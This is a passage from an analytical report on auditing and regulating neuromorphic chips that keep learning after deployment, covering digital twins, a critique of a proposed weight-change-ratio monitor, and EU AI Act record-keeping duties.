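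An exact twin on an ordinary computer would fall behind the chip, but a second chip of the same design could serve as the twin. The overseer can pause the second chip, alter it or let probes slow it down without disturbing the first. This doesn't work for analog chips, because device mismatch makes two chips of the same design behave differently.

Finally, engineers can limit how much a chip may learn. They can switch plasticity off between audits, allow it only in part of the network, or stop the chip when too many weights change. The less a chip learns, the longer an earlier inspection stays relevant, but the less the chip can adapt.

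### Do AI rules fit neuromorphic chips?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, propose a way to monitor such learning. Their broader argument is that AI rules assume fixed, centrally trained models on conventional hardware. They focus on the EU AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and argue that neuromorphic chips undermine three regulatory tools.

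Compute thresholds use the number of arithmetic operations to indicate how capable or risky a model is. The EU sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, used 10²⁶. Kashif and colleagues argue that such counts don't suit spiking chips, which compute only when spikes arrive, so a powerful system could stay below the threshold.

Kashif and colleagues' main example is IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters at about 73 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100 GPU and with 2.5 times lower latency. The comparison favors NorthPole because it processed 28 requests at once while the GPU processed one. The thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and NorthPole only ran a trained one, so the example doesn't show that the thresholds fail.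 The argument would be stronger for a large model trained on spiking hardware, but Kashif and colleagues give no example of one.

Their objection to weight inspection is more convincing. If a chip keeps learning, a copy of its weights soon becomes outdated, and so may any certificate based on it. They add that analog changes are hard to record, freeze or reproduce, and that small differences in weights can alter the behavior of a whole network. They think behavioral tests alone aren't enough, because some failures show only in the network's internal dynamics. They recommend studying those dynamics directly, for example by examining which stable patterns the network settles into and how close it is to instability.

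This applies well to nanowire networks but less well to some other chips. BrainScaleS-2 has digital weight settings that engineers can read and learning that they can switch off, although they still have to measure its circuits. NorthPole's weights stay fixed while it runs a model. Loihi 2 is digital and can also run networks with fixed weights, as in the fruit-fly experiment. Kashif and colleagues discuss these chips together with analog ones that learn, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

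Their third concern is dataset records. Regulators expect developers to document training data, but a chip that learns from its surroundings has no separate training phase. It may learn from people who never gave consent, and nobody may be able to trace a bias to its source. The input log that an exact twin needs would show what the chip had learned from, but storing everything a camera or microphone picks up would make the consent problem worse.

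Kashif and colleagues suggest sorting chips by how easy they are to govern, and building protected audit logs and fixed energy limits into them. They also want makers to publish how much energy their chips use per output. This figure would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor measure of risk because a more efficient chip can do the same harm with less energy.

### The weight-change ratio

Their proposal for monitoring learning is the weight-change ratio:

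ratio = weights modified in a time window / all weights

According to Kashif and colleagues, many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag when learning has just changed a synapse, though they don't name any such chips. A monitor would sample these flags at regular intervals and publish the share that are set in a log. A low, steady share would suggest that the model is mostly frozen, and a sudden rise could indicate adaptation, a change in the inputs or tampering. If the share passed a limit, the operator could slow the system down or isolate it. Because the monitor wouldn't need to export the weights, the method could be acceptable to companies that want to keep them secret.

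The ratio counts changes without measuring them. Consider a chip with 131,072 weights on a scale from 0 to 63, as on BrainScaleS-2, and an alarm limit of 1%:

| What happens in one window | Ratio | Largest lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning raises 13,107 weights by one step | 10% | 1 step |
| Learning raises 10 weights from 0 to 63 | 0.008% | 63 steps |
| Every weight rises by one step and falls back | 100% | none |
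| An attacker overwrites 10,000 weights without using the learning rule | 0% | up to 63 steps |

The flag triggers in the first and third cases, which may be harmless, but not in the second or fourth. Ten strong synapses could be enough to make the neuron in the earlier lock example spike for an invalid code. To catch the attacker, the flag would have to respond to every write to the weight memory, whatever caused it. It would still miss drift in an analog memory array, where conductances change without any write.

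Slow changes can also stay below the limit. If a random 0.1% of the weights change in every window, 63% will have changed at least once after 1,000 windows.

The ratio also depends on how engineers program the learning rule. In every round of Pong, Wunderlich and colleagues' chip updated all 1,024 weights, while their simulation updated only the 32 whose inputs had spiked. If every update raised a flag, the ratio would be 100% on the chip and 3% in the simulation, although both learned the same game by the same rule. A limit on the ratio that suits one chip could therefore be useless for another.

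Some of these problems have simple remedies. A processor on the chip could compare the weights with a protected copy from the last audit and report the largest change, the total change and the number of weights that differ. This would reveal the ten large changes, the attack and the slow accumulation, still without exporting any weights. It wouldn't show what the changes do, but an unusual report could trigger a reading of the weights, which the overseer could then test in the twin.

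### Records under the EU AI Act

Kashif and colleagues write that the AI Act requires models to be inspectable and replicable, and they cite Article 13 for the duty to document them. Article 13 covers the information that providers give to organizations that use their systems. Article 11 requires the technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents.

The Act also allows for systems that keep learning. Its definition of an AI system, in the edition published by the Future of Life Institute, includes systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment". As adopted in 2024, the Act doesn't treat such learning as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned and documented the changes.

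Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs: to identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, to support monitoring after the product is on the market, and to monitor the system's operation.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, they will start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

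The Act doesn't specify which data the logs must contain, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. Current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. So a provider probably doesn't have to record every spike or weight.

A twin's records could probably meet part of the duty. Its input measurements, such as spikes, temperatures and weight changes, record events on the chip. Failed residual tests would also be relevant, because they may reveal a risk or an unplanned modification. The twin's simulated voltages are estimates, so they can support an investigation but can't replace a record of what happened. In the technical documentation, the provider could describe how the twin works, how engineers calibrated it and which inputs they tested it on.

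Article 12 applies to the system's whole lifetime, so a chip whose twin runs only during audits would still need an ordinary log the rest of the time.
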